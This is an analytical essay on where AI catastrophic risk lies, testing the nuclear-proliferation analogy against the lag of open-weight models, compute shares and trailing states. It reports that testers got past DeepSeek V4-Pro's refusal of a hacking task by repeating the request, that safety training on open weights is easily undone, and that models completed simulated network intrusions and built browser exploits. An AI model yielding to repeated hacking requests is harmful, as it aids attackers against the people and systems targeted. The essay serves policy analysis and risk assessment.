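# Superpowers, small states and companies: where the nuclear analogy fails in locating the sources of AI catastrophic risk

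## The nuclear-age conclusion and the four assumptions behind it

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large part of humanity or permanently ends humanity's control over its own future. Nuclear war is the classic man-made example. The usual conclusion is that the danger came mainly from two superpowers, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), because only their arsenals were large enough for a war that could wreck civilisation. Proliferators, the states that acquired or sought the bomb later and in small numbers, caused much diplomatic alarm, but neither North Korea nor Iran could have caused the worst outcome alone.

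The United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, while Russia, Iran and North Korea trail well behind. Whether the two leaders therefore carry nearly all of the risk, as the leading nuclear powers did, depends on why that conclusion held for nuclear weapons. The reasons go beyond the size of the arsenals.

### What the arsenals show

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that nine states had 12,187 nuclear warheads between them in January 2026. The military stockpile in the right-hand column excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

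| State | All warheads | Military stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 4,400 |
| United States | 5,042 | 3,700 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 370 | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |

Russia and the United States together have 10,462 of these warheads, almost 86%. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated), published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives the same total and share, but this is weak confirmation because the same two researchers lead both counts. The North Korean figure is among the less certain ones. The country has probably assembled about 60 warheads, but it may have enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes) for at least 90.

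If harm rises in proportion to the number of warheads fired, and each side fires either all of its warheads or none, then expected harm is the probability of firing multiplied by the number of warheads. North Korea has 60 warheads and the superpowers have 10,462, so North Korea would have to be about 174 times as likely to fire to match their expected harm. Excluding retired warheads lowers the ratio to 135.

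This is crude because it treats two hostile arsenals as one and ignores what the warheads hit and how powerful they are, although American warheads alone range from 0.3 to 455 kilotons. A state at war also would not necessarily fire everything. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress ordered, treats the use of about half an arsenal as more likely.

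The assumption that harm is proportional to the number of warheads is a larger problem. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for philanthropists, argues that harm rises faster than the size of the war, because only the largest exchanges threaten modern civilisation as a whole. The National Academies describe an effect in the opposite direction, in which more smoke may block little additional sunlight once smoke in the upper atmosphere is thick enough. To match the superpowers' expected harm, North Korea would have to be about 30,000 times as likely as they are to fire its arsenal if harm grew with the square of the number of warheads, and 13 times as likely if it grew with the square root. Even 13 times is a large difference, so the conclusion holds even if harm is far from proportional to the number of warheads.

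Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists still disagree about how much the soot from burning cities would cool the planet, an effect called nuclear winter. Nobody knows the annual probability of nuclear war either, and one estimate that Founders Pledge cites ranges from 0.1% to 10%.

### The four assumptions

The arsenal ratio of 174 supports a conclusion about risk only under four assumptions: scarcity, scale, state custody and decision.

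Scarcity means that few actors can acquire the means of catastrophe. The superpowers dominate the sum partly because there are so few other holders. One small holder has to be 174 times as likely to fire as the superpowers to match them, but the required probability for each holder falls as their number grows. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might obtain military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s, as Carl Robichaud recounts in the magazine Asterisk. If 25 states had 60 warheads each, each state would have to be only seven times as likely to fire as the superpowers for the group to match them. With 174 such states, each would have to be only as likely to fire as the superpowers.

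Another assumption is scale, meaning that harm grows at least roughly with the size of the stockpile. The National Academies propose four scenarios for future modelling, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 detonations. Going by the SIPRI table, only the United States and Russia could fight the largest. A regional pair such as India and Pakistan could fight the one with 150. If a single detonation could do as much harm as 2,000, the table would not show who endangers the world, because any holder would count as much as any other.

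State custody means that states hold the weapons and keep control of them. A warhead is an object under guard, and copying one requires fissile material and a weapons programme. SIPRI's researchers estimate that 100 to 120 American bombs are at air bases in allied European countries, but even these remain in American custody. Custody never covered knowledge, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, months after a US intelligence report had given 1950 as the earliest possible date. But a stolen design cannot be made into a weapon without fissile material, so an analyst could use a list of arsenals to see where the danger lay and expect the list to stay roughly accurate for years.

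The assumption about decision is that catastrophe requires a choice by someone who holds the weapons. Deterrence, the practice of preventing an attack by threatening retaliation, depends on this assumption, since a threat works only on someone who can decide otherwise. The best-known near misses also fit it, including the false alarm of 1983, when a Soviet officer judged a warning of American missiles to be mistaken. The assumption supports the nuclear conclusion in two ways. It limits the probability that a small state will launch, because a leader in Pyongyang who does so can expect destruction in return. It also places the most dangerous decisions in the superpowers' capitals. Kristensen and Korda attribute nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert to Russia and the United States, whose leaders would have the least time to tell a real attack from a false one.

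The ratio loses much of its meaning if any one of the four assumptions fails. If the weapon were cheap, many more actors would hold it. If one weapon were enough, the size of a stockpile would not matter, and if anybody could copy it, everybody could have what the superpowers have. If it could go off without an order, there would be nobody to deter.

### Why only nine states have the bomb

Scarcity is the assumption forecasters expected to fail. Most classified and academic studies between 1949 and 1964 concluded that nuclear weapons would inevitably spread widely, and after India's 1974 test the US Central Intelligence Agency listed ten more countries as candidates to acquire them. Since then only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads in 1989. Robichaud asks why in an article in Asterisk.

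Cost did more than secrecy to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because the knowledge spread early. A weapons programme takes years and crowds out other spending, though a determined government can sustain one even in a poor country. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later prime minister of Pakistan, said Pakistanis would eat grass or leaves to pay for a bomb, and Pakistan eventually built one.

The facilities are also hard to do without and hard to hide. Bomb fuel is either highly enriched uranium, which comes from enrichment plants, or plutonium, which comes from reprocessing plants, and inspectors can single out both kinds of plant. In 1974 the exporting countries drew up a "trigger list" of equipment that they would sell only under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. The system had a major weakness because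 inspectors looked only at what governments chose to declare. In the 1990s the IAEA discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had a covert weapons programme.

The superpowers were rivals in almost everything else, but they worked together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without the bomb promised not to acquire it. The United States offered its allies protection if they did not acquire nuclear weapons of their own, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions inside the Warsaw Pact. States that tried anyway risked sanctions or bombing. The United Nations authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.

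Robichaud nevertheless gives most weight to governments' choices. From the 1950s, a dozen countries, including Sweden, Canada and Australia, seriously considered or pursued the bomb, and most gave it up after weighing the benefits and drawbacks. About two dozen still keep some of the capacity to build one as a hedge. Technical ability has therefore spread much further than the weapons, which are scarce largely because governments decided to keep them scarce and enforced that decision.

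Nuclear renunciation is a weak basis for arguments about other technologies, because governments that renounced the bomb gave up a weapon with almost no everyday use and often received an ally's protection in exchange. Renouncing advanced AI would mean giving up medicines, software and economic growth along with the danger, and it is hard to see which ally could compensate a government for that.

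### Dissent within nuclear thought

Some scholars of nuclear weapons dispute that the small arsenals matter little. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), a debate between two American political scientists, Kenneth Waltz argued that even a few warheads make leaders cautious, so slow proliferation might keep the peace. Scott Sagan replied that the military organisations handling the weapons have their own routines, blind spots and interests. Officers may favour a preventive war, fail to protect the weapons against a first strike, or let safety standards fall. He argued that new nuclear states often lack the firm civilian control that might correct these failings.

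Sagan's argument raises the estimated probability that weapons in a small arsenal will go off, but it doesn't change the size of the arsenals. He didn't quantify the increase, and he certainly didn't claim anything close to a factor of 174. His earlier book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) had documented close calls inside the American nuclear forces, so organisational failure also adds to the risk from the superpowers.

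Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale University, thinks the picture of two superpowers is out of date. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) writes that nuclear weapons are more deeply embedded in international politics than during the Cold War, and that this now holds for second- and third-tier countries too. He thinks new technology makes matters worse, because AI combined with drones, sensors in space and hacked phones can track targets that used to survive by moving or hiding, including many missiles. A state with 60 warheads presumably has more to fear from this than one with thousands, and more reason to fire before it loses them. If so, technology developed by the leading powers would raise the risk from small states.

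The probabilities give the dissenters some support. Founders Pledge reports that the researcher Luisa Rodriguez averaged several estimates and got a 1.1% annual chance of any nuclear war and a 0.38% chance of one between the United States and Russia. If the two averages are comparable, a nuclear war elsewhere is about twice as likely as one between the superpowers. A superpower war would still carry more expected harm if it did more than about twice the damage of an average nuclear war elsewhere, and the superpowers' usable stockpile is more than twenty times that of India and Pakistan combined.

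Rodriguez's *Which nuclear wars should worry us most?*, published by Rethink Priorities, ranks a war between Russia and the United States first and one between India and Pakistan second. It scores each war from 1 to 3 on arsenals, population and probability, then adds the scores. This understates large differences, because an arsenal many times larger can add at most two points. But unlike a count of warheads, the method accounts for the fact that a small arsenal near crowded cities can kill a great many people.

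Small powers can also draw large ones into a war. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. Both governments took care to keep the fighting conventional, but Kristensen and Korda regard rapid, unexpected escalation as a serious and lingering concern. James Scouras, a nuclear-risk specialist who reviewed the Founders Pledge guide, wants more effort to stop small nuclear wars from growing into large ones. If a regional war did grow this way, the superpowers' warheads would do most of the killing. We could attribute the war to the superpowers because of their arsenals, or partly to the small states because their conflict started it. Both attributions are correct, but they lead to different policies. The same difficulty arises in AI whenever a trailing state uses a model built by a company in a leading state.

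### The same argument about AI

A current AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by running huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips to adjust the weights. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model and run it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. A new capability appears first in a frontier model and later in a model that others can obtain, and much of the argument about trailing states depends on the length of that lag.

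Running a finished model also takes computing power, called inference compute, and the supply of it limits how many copies can work at once. This limit matters more now that many models act as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line, whereas earlier chatbots only answered questions. Whoever has plenty of inference compute can use agents as a large workforce.

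Misuse is harm that a person or state deliberately causes with an AI system, for instance by having it break into a power company's network. It is hard to prevent because AI, like nuclear technology, is dual-use. A system that can find software flaws for the owner to repair can also find them for an intruder. Misalignment, by contrast, occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developer and user did not intend. Nuclear weapons can go off by accident, but a warhead has no aims, so nuclear strategy offers little guidance on this kind of failure.

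In its best form, the argument from the nuclear age starts from the scarcity of means. Training a frontier model takes more money and more advanced chips than nearly any state can assemble. The cost already ran to hundreds of millions of dollars when Robichaud wrote in Asterisk. He pointed out that outsiders can locate and observe the necessary computing centres, much as they can a plant that makes bomb fuel. The assumption about scale also seems to hold, since a state with a hundred times the inference compute can run about a hundred times as many copies of the same model. The companies that build the best models can guard the weights, and the governments of the United States and China can supervise or coerce those companies. In cases of misuse, at least, somebody has to decide to do harm.

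On this view, misalignment increases the leading states' share of the risk, because a system capable of escaping human control should appear first where developers build the most capable systems, rather than in Iran or North Korea. Rivalry between the leading states also increases their share, since a government that fears losing a race has reason to skip tests. By the same reasoning, a trailing state with a modest computing centre and borrowed models is like a country with a handful of warheads, able to do terrible local damage but not to end civilisation.

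This is a serious argument, and the comparison behind it is common. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched academic databases and the web and found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or strategy. They cover the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz left out works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or made no recommendations, so casual uses of the analogy must be far more numerous. The review doesn't show what share of all AI governance research relies on the comparison, because it included only works that do.

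Critics object that the two technologies are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology that consists largely of software. States ran the early nuclear programmes, while private companies lead in AI. AI also develops faster, and there is no shared understanding of its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that many uses of the analogy don't require a close resemblance. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts for describing rivalry, as in proposals to deter attempts to rush to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage them. Past failures to control nuclear weapons also serve as warnings. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and an AI treaty that froze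 one country's lead could be received the same way. Ambitious proposals for AI are also easier to raise because statesmen once seriously discussed giving up the bomb.

The reply is convincing for those purposes, but it does not cover the claim that leaders carry most of the risk from AI because superpowers carried most of the risk from nuclear weapons. That claim applies a conclusion about nuclear weapons to AI, so it depends on the two being alike in four particular respects. A difference such as the speed of progress may matter little to it. The role of private companies, however, bears directly on the assumption of state custody. The commercial value of AI bears on the assumption of scarcity, because much of the reason so many governments had for not building the bomb does not apply to a commercially valuable technology.

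Two works that Hatz summarises raise doubts about custody in particular. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied the Manhattan Project, found that Soviet spies had penetrated it, and he expects that the key ideas of an AI project would leak at a similar rate even under comparable security. A rival who stole the ideas for a bomb still needed uranium or plutonium. Girish Sastry and colleagues favour controlling chips as the closest equivalent to controlling fissile material, yet concede that releasing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Once the weights are public, a state that could not have trained the model needs only enough computing power to run it.

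## Open-weight models: how fast AI capability spreads

The scarcity assumption concerns who can obtain the means of catastrophe, and with AI that may be a much larger group than the few who can afford to build them. Several companies, most of them Chinese, publish the weights of models close to the frontier. It therefore matters how long a new capability stays with the company that first developed it.

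### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

Open-weight models once trailed closed ones by more than a year. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of scores on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, finds that Meta's open Llama-3-405B took that long to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. Only four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, the first really capable open model of this kind. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by Epoch AI, an institute that measures AI progress, describes R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

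R1 attracted more excitement than use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with it, which is surely an exaggeration, but argues that the models of mid-2026 are a real change. Two models from Beijing companies, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a large business.

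The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) in tests by the evaluator Arena. Until then, American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Moonshot later published the model's weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed reported, and has since done the same with a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The French company Mistral also released the weights of Large 4, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

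A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a company permanently loses all of these options when it publishes the weights. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI's testers seldom needed to undo it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, they repeated the request a few times until it complied.

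### Measuring the lag

The usual way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to take an open model's test score and find when a closed model first reached it. This gives the lag at one level of capability, which can be short even when the best closed model is far ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one widely used index, matching a version of GPT-5 that was 3.4 months older, but the best closed model had by then reached 60.

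Epoch AI applies the method to its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 ECI points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. In an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

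"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch AI resamples its benchmark scores many times, recalculates the index for each sample, and treats an open model as having caught up if it wins at least 5% of the comparisons. If the open model's score must be higher, the average lag grows from four months to six. The frontier's growth rate also suggests a longer lag. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 8 points equals about seven months of progress. The lenient standard probably also helps explain why Epoch's average lag for 2023 to 2025 is only three months, although GPT-4's lead lasted more than a year.

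Epoch gives two reasons why even its own estimate may be too short. Closed developers don't always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), provides evidence on the second point. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public programming benchmark, against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private benchmark, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap may be wider on the private benchmark only because it is harder. Bad hosting is unlikely to explain the gap, because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and reproduced results that Z.ai had published. CAISI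 judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025.

Forecasts that open models will soon catch up have a poor record so far. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extended the trend on a single index and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin didn't believe the projection, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had barely changed from just under five months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on December 3, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

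Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. It finds that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, and Dborin's experience with a straight-line extrapolation is another good reason to discount this projection.

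### The lag in hacking

General averages may hide the capabilities that matter most for catastrophic risk. Of these, governments have tested hacking most thoroughly. AISI used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and several "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it on the short tasks, and got about as far on the ranges as a model almost seven months older. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months slightly understates the lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the main range than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier.

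The lag was shorter than the six to ten months AISI had found in its internal tests of open models from 2025. But the comparison mostly covers the period before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview brought one of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the previous trend in cyber capability, so an open model could keep pace with that trend and still be far behind Mythos Preview.

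Kimi K3 was an early test of this. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on a simulated company network, using a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 also tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. It never gained full control, meaning the ability to run any code on the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average.

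Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one of its ten attempts. The network had no defenders and the evaluators gave the model its initial access, so the task was easier than breaking into a real bank. Only four of the models tested earlier had completed the attack, and all were closed.

The main estimates compare as follows.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
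| Epoch AI | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| CAISI | General capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General capability of GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
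| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | About 3 months |

Estimates from government testers and the stricter versions of Epoch's calculation mostly put the lag of open models at four to eight months, which is short even at the upper end. This range is more reliable than the lower estimates, which tend to come from public benchmarks, where open models look their best.

### From data centres to home computers

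The best open models are too large for a home computer. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. A top gaming card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model would take more than forty of them. A government, a company or a well-funded criminal group can rent or buy equivalent hardware, but an individual would struggle to.

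In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched earlier frontier performance within a year. A new capability therefore spreads in steps. Only the developer has it for some months, then organisations with powerful hardware can run a similar model, and after about a year hobbyists can too. This assumes that small models improve as much at dangerous skills as at ordinary tests, which Epoch's general finding doesn't establish.

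### Why followers catch up quickly

Better algorithms are one cause. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, such as cleaning the training data or activating only part of a large model for each word. According to Epoch's data, OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4. Twenty-one months later, DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as many, to train V3, which has a higher ECI score.

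Hardware gets cheaper at the same time. Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos (2023), in *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*, found that the computing power per dollar of machine learning chips doubles about every two years. This is slower than algorithmic progress, but a follower benefits from both.

Followers also learn from what others publish. Google described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in an open paper in 2017, and DeepSeek published an account of how it trained R1. Even when a company keeps its method secret, competitors learn from the product's release that such a product is possible and roughly what kind of effort it takes.

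The most disputed cause is distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers may include whole chains of reasoning or records of how an agent completed a task, which are expensive to create from scratch. The developer can do this through the service that the strong model's owner sells to the public, without having the model's weights.

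American companies regard this distillation as a form of theft. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with all three, and we can't tell from the number of exchanges how much their models improved from them. Chinese developers also have capable researchers and their own innovations, so nobody outside the companies can say how long the lag would be without distillation.

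The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than in other fields. A plausible reason is that closed models refuse many requests to write attacks, which leaves fewer good answers to copy. If so, distillation spreads useful skills faster than dangerous ones, and companies could slow the dangerous ones further by guarding their models' outputs. But this is a guess about one model. A developer could also train for hacking directly, and a state would have an obvious reason to pay for that.

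### What a fixed capability costs after two years

According to Mozilla, Washington has already debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. If every company did stop publishing weights, followers would have to train their own models, and the spread of capability would depend on how fast the cost of reaching a given level falls.

If a training run costs *C* today and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the same capability costs *C* / *gᵗ* after *t* years. For a run that costs $100 million today:

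| Yearly efficiency gain | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | $33 million | $11 million |
| 6x | $17 million | $2.8 million |
| 60x | $1.7 million | $28,000 |

All three rates come from published estimates. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is close to 3x a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated roughly 6x a year. Aaron Scher's essay *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) argues for the highest rate.

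The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 3x estimate is based on how well a model predicts the next word of a text, so it leaves out much of what developers do after initial training, such as teaching a model to reason. The 6x estimate uses benchmark scores and picks up some of those later improvements. Scher measures how little computation later models need to match a score that a frontier model reached earlier. That is the right comparison for someone worried about followers, but it counts distillation as efficiency because it leaves out the computation used to train the stronger model being copied.

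The estimated gain also depends heavily on which models are compared. Going from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3 gives a gain of about 2.8x a year, which is a minimum because V3 is the better model. In Epoch's data, the May 2025 version of R1 matches the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an eighth of the computation, three months later. That would be a gain of several thousand times a year, which is absurd. The difference is mostly because Anthropic hadn't been trying to reach that score with as little computation as possible.

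A steady 60x is hard to believe for similar reasons. At that rate, a developer could have matched the original GPT-4 after three years with about 10²⁰ operations. No developer is known to have done so with anywhere near that few, and Alibaba used a thousand times as many in 2023 to train Qwen-7B, a far weaker model. The high rate may well describe the first months after a new capability appears, when there is plenty of waste to remove and a strong model to copy from. After two years, a cost nearer to $3 million or $10 million seems more likely than $28,000.

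If the estimates cover only algorithms, cheaper hardware would roughly halve each second-year figure. But the price of a training run excludes salaries, failed attempts and preliminary experiments, which can easily cost more than the run. Neither point changes the conclusion much. A capability that only a few companies could afford today would be within reach of most governments in two years, even if nobody gave it away, provided they could find the staff and chips.

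### Compared with the spread of the bomb

The United States tested its first nuclear weapon in 1945, followed by the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964, India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The gaps between one country and the next ranged from three to 24 years. Even with spies inside the American project, the Soviet Union took four years to catch up, six to twelve times as long as the usual estimates of the open-weight lag.

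The number of new holders differs even more. Each country's first nuclear test added one state to the list of nuclear powers. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, every government and company with the hardware to run the model could download it that day at almost no cost.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) attributes the difference between AI and nuclear technology to excludability, the degree to which someone can keep others from using a resource. The countries that controlled uranium and plutonium could act as an export cartel, but AI has no comparable ingredient. Chips come closest, yet smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced ones into China, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. On this account, export controls delay the spread of AI, and what matters is how to use the delay. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the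 AI Revolution*, thinks AI does resemble nuclear technology in its risks, but also identifies the speed of its spread as the key difference.

The same AI Frontiers commentary also makes a point for the other side. An AI model's value depends on how good it is, while a nuclear weapon's value is close to binary because even an old, crude one changes how other states treat its owner. A country that gets last year's model therefore doesn't gain the kind of status North Korea gained with its 2006 nuclear test, and those in the lead may have something much better by then.

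### Leaders still get there first

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown develop this point into the best defence of the view that the leaders matter most. They distinguish two effects of cheaper and more efficient computing. The access effect lets more actors afford to train a model of a given performance. The performance effect lets every actor, including the leaders, train a better model with the same budget. The developers with the largest budgets therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, and they can keep their lead while older capabilities spread to everyone else.

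For example, if a leader spends $100 million on a training run and efficiency improves by 3x a year, a follower can match that model two years later for about $11 million. But by then $100 million also buys the leader nine times as much effective computing power as before, so if both budgets stay the same, the leader still has nine times as much as the follower.

In reality, the leaders' budgets grow. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by about 2.4x a year since 2016. At that rate, the leader spends $576 million after two years and has about 52 times the follower's effective computing power. The cost of any fixed capability falls while the cost of staying at the frontier rises, and headlines about "cheap" AI often refer to the first cost while those about "expensive" AI refer to the second.

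If Pilz, Heim and Brown are right, a new danger will most likely appear first in a leading developer's model. The jump in hacking ability in April 2026 fits this pattern, since it came from one of the richest developers and the best open model in July could not repeat the hardest part of it. Leading developers are also the ones who can test for such dangers, warn others, and use their better models to strengthen defences before weaker versions become public.

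Much of this argument is sound, and leading developers still matter even though their capabilities spread. But being first with a capability is different from being the only one who has it. Even after sixty years, almost no other state had an arsenal as large as those of the nuclear superpowers. An AI developer has a new capability to itself for perhaps four to eight months, after which access to hardware is the main limit on how many others can have it. Pilz, Heim and Brown accept this and want governments to prepare for dangerous models being widely available.

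The disagreement is about whether the harm depends on how capable a model is or on how far it is behind the best one. In a contest between two armies or intelligence services, relative strength matters, and the performance effect favours the leader. If a fixed level of skill is enough to do terrible damage, an outdated model that reaches it is as dangerous as ever, unless someone has used the head start to put a defence in place.

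In software, such a defence can exist and still reach users too late. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a freely available model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The developers had already published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users, which left attackers days to exploit the flaws. A stronger closed model can help find and repair flaws earlier, but it can't make hundreds of millions of people update their browsers.

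AI capabilities are therefore scarce only for their first few months. Access to model weights no longer holds back a state that trails far behind, and what it can do with them depends largely on how many chips it has to run them.

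## Russia, Iran and North Korea: little computing power, borrowed models

Russia, Iran and North Korea have very few AI chips, yet all three use AI for espionage, propaganda or fraud. In most of the documented cases, they use American models running on American companies' chips. Counting warheads gives a fair idea of how dangerous a nuclear state is, but counting a country's own chips, the nearest equivalent for AI, would miss these uses.

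### Who has the chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled a dataset of large clusters of AI chips and found that the United States had about 75% of their combined performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* starts with customs records instead and finds similar shares.

| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
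| Performance of large AI clusters, March 2025 (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| AI computing power acquired since 2022, as of October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 72% | 10% | 18% |

The first row covers only 10% to 20% of existing clusters, because many companies disclose little about their hardware. The second row uses a different method and leads to much the same conclusion.

Russia and the United States have almost the same number of warheads, but the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The United States would be the only superpower if chips were the sole measure, yet Chinese companies publish models only a few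 months behind the best American ones. Even between the two leading countries, then, computing power is only a rough indicator of what a country's models can do.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit). Going by Epoch AI's shares, about 12 million of these are in the United States, 1.7 million in China and 3 million everywhere else. That 3 million covers Russia, Iran and North Korea along with Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and the rest of the world.

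### What the three states have of their own

American export rules bar the sale of advanced AI chips to all three countries, but some chips get through. GZERO Media, citing a Bloomberg analysis of trade data, reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company sold more than 1,000 Dell servers with H100 chips to Russian companies between April and August 2024. At the usual eight chips per server, that is over 8,000 chips, or about 0.05% of the world total.

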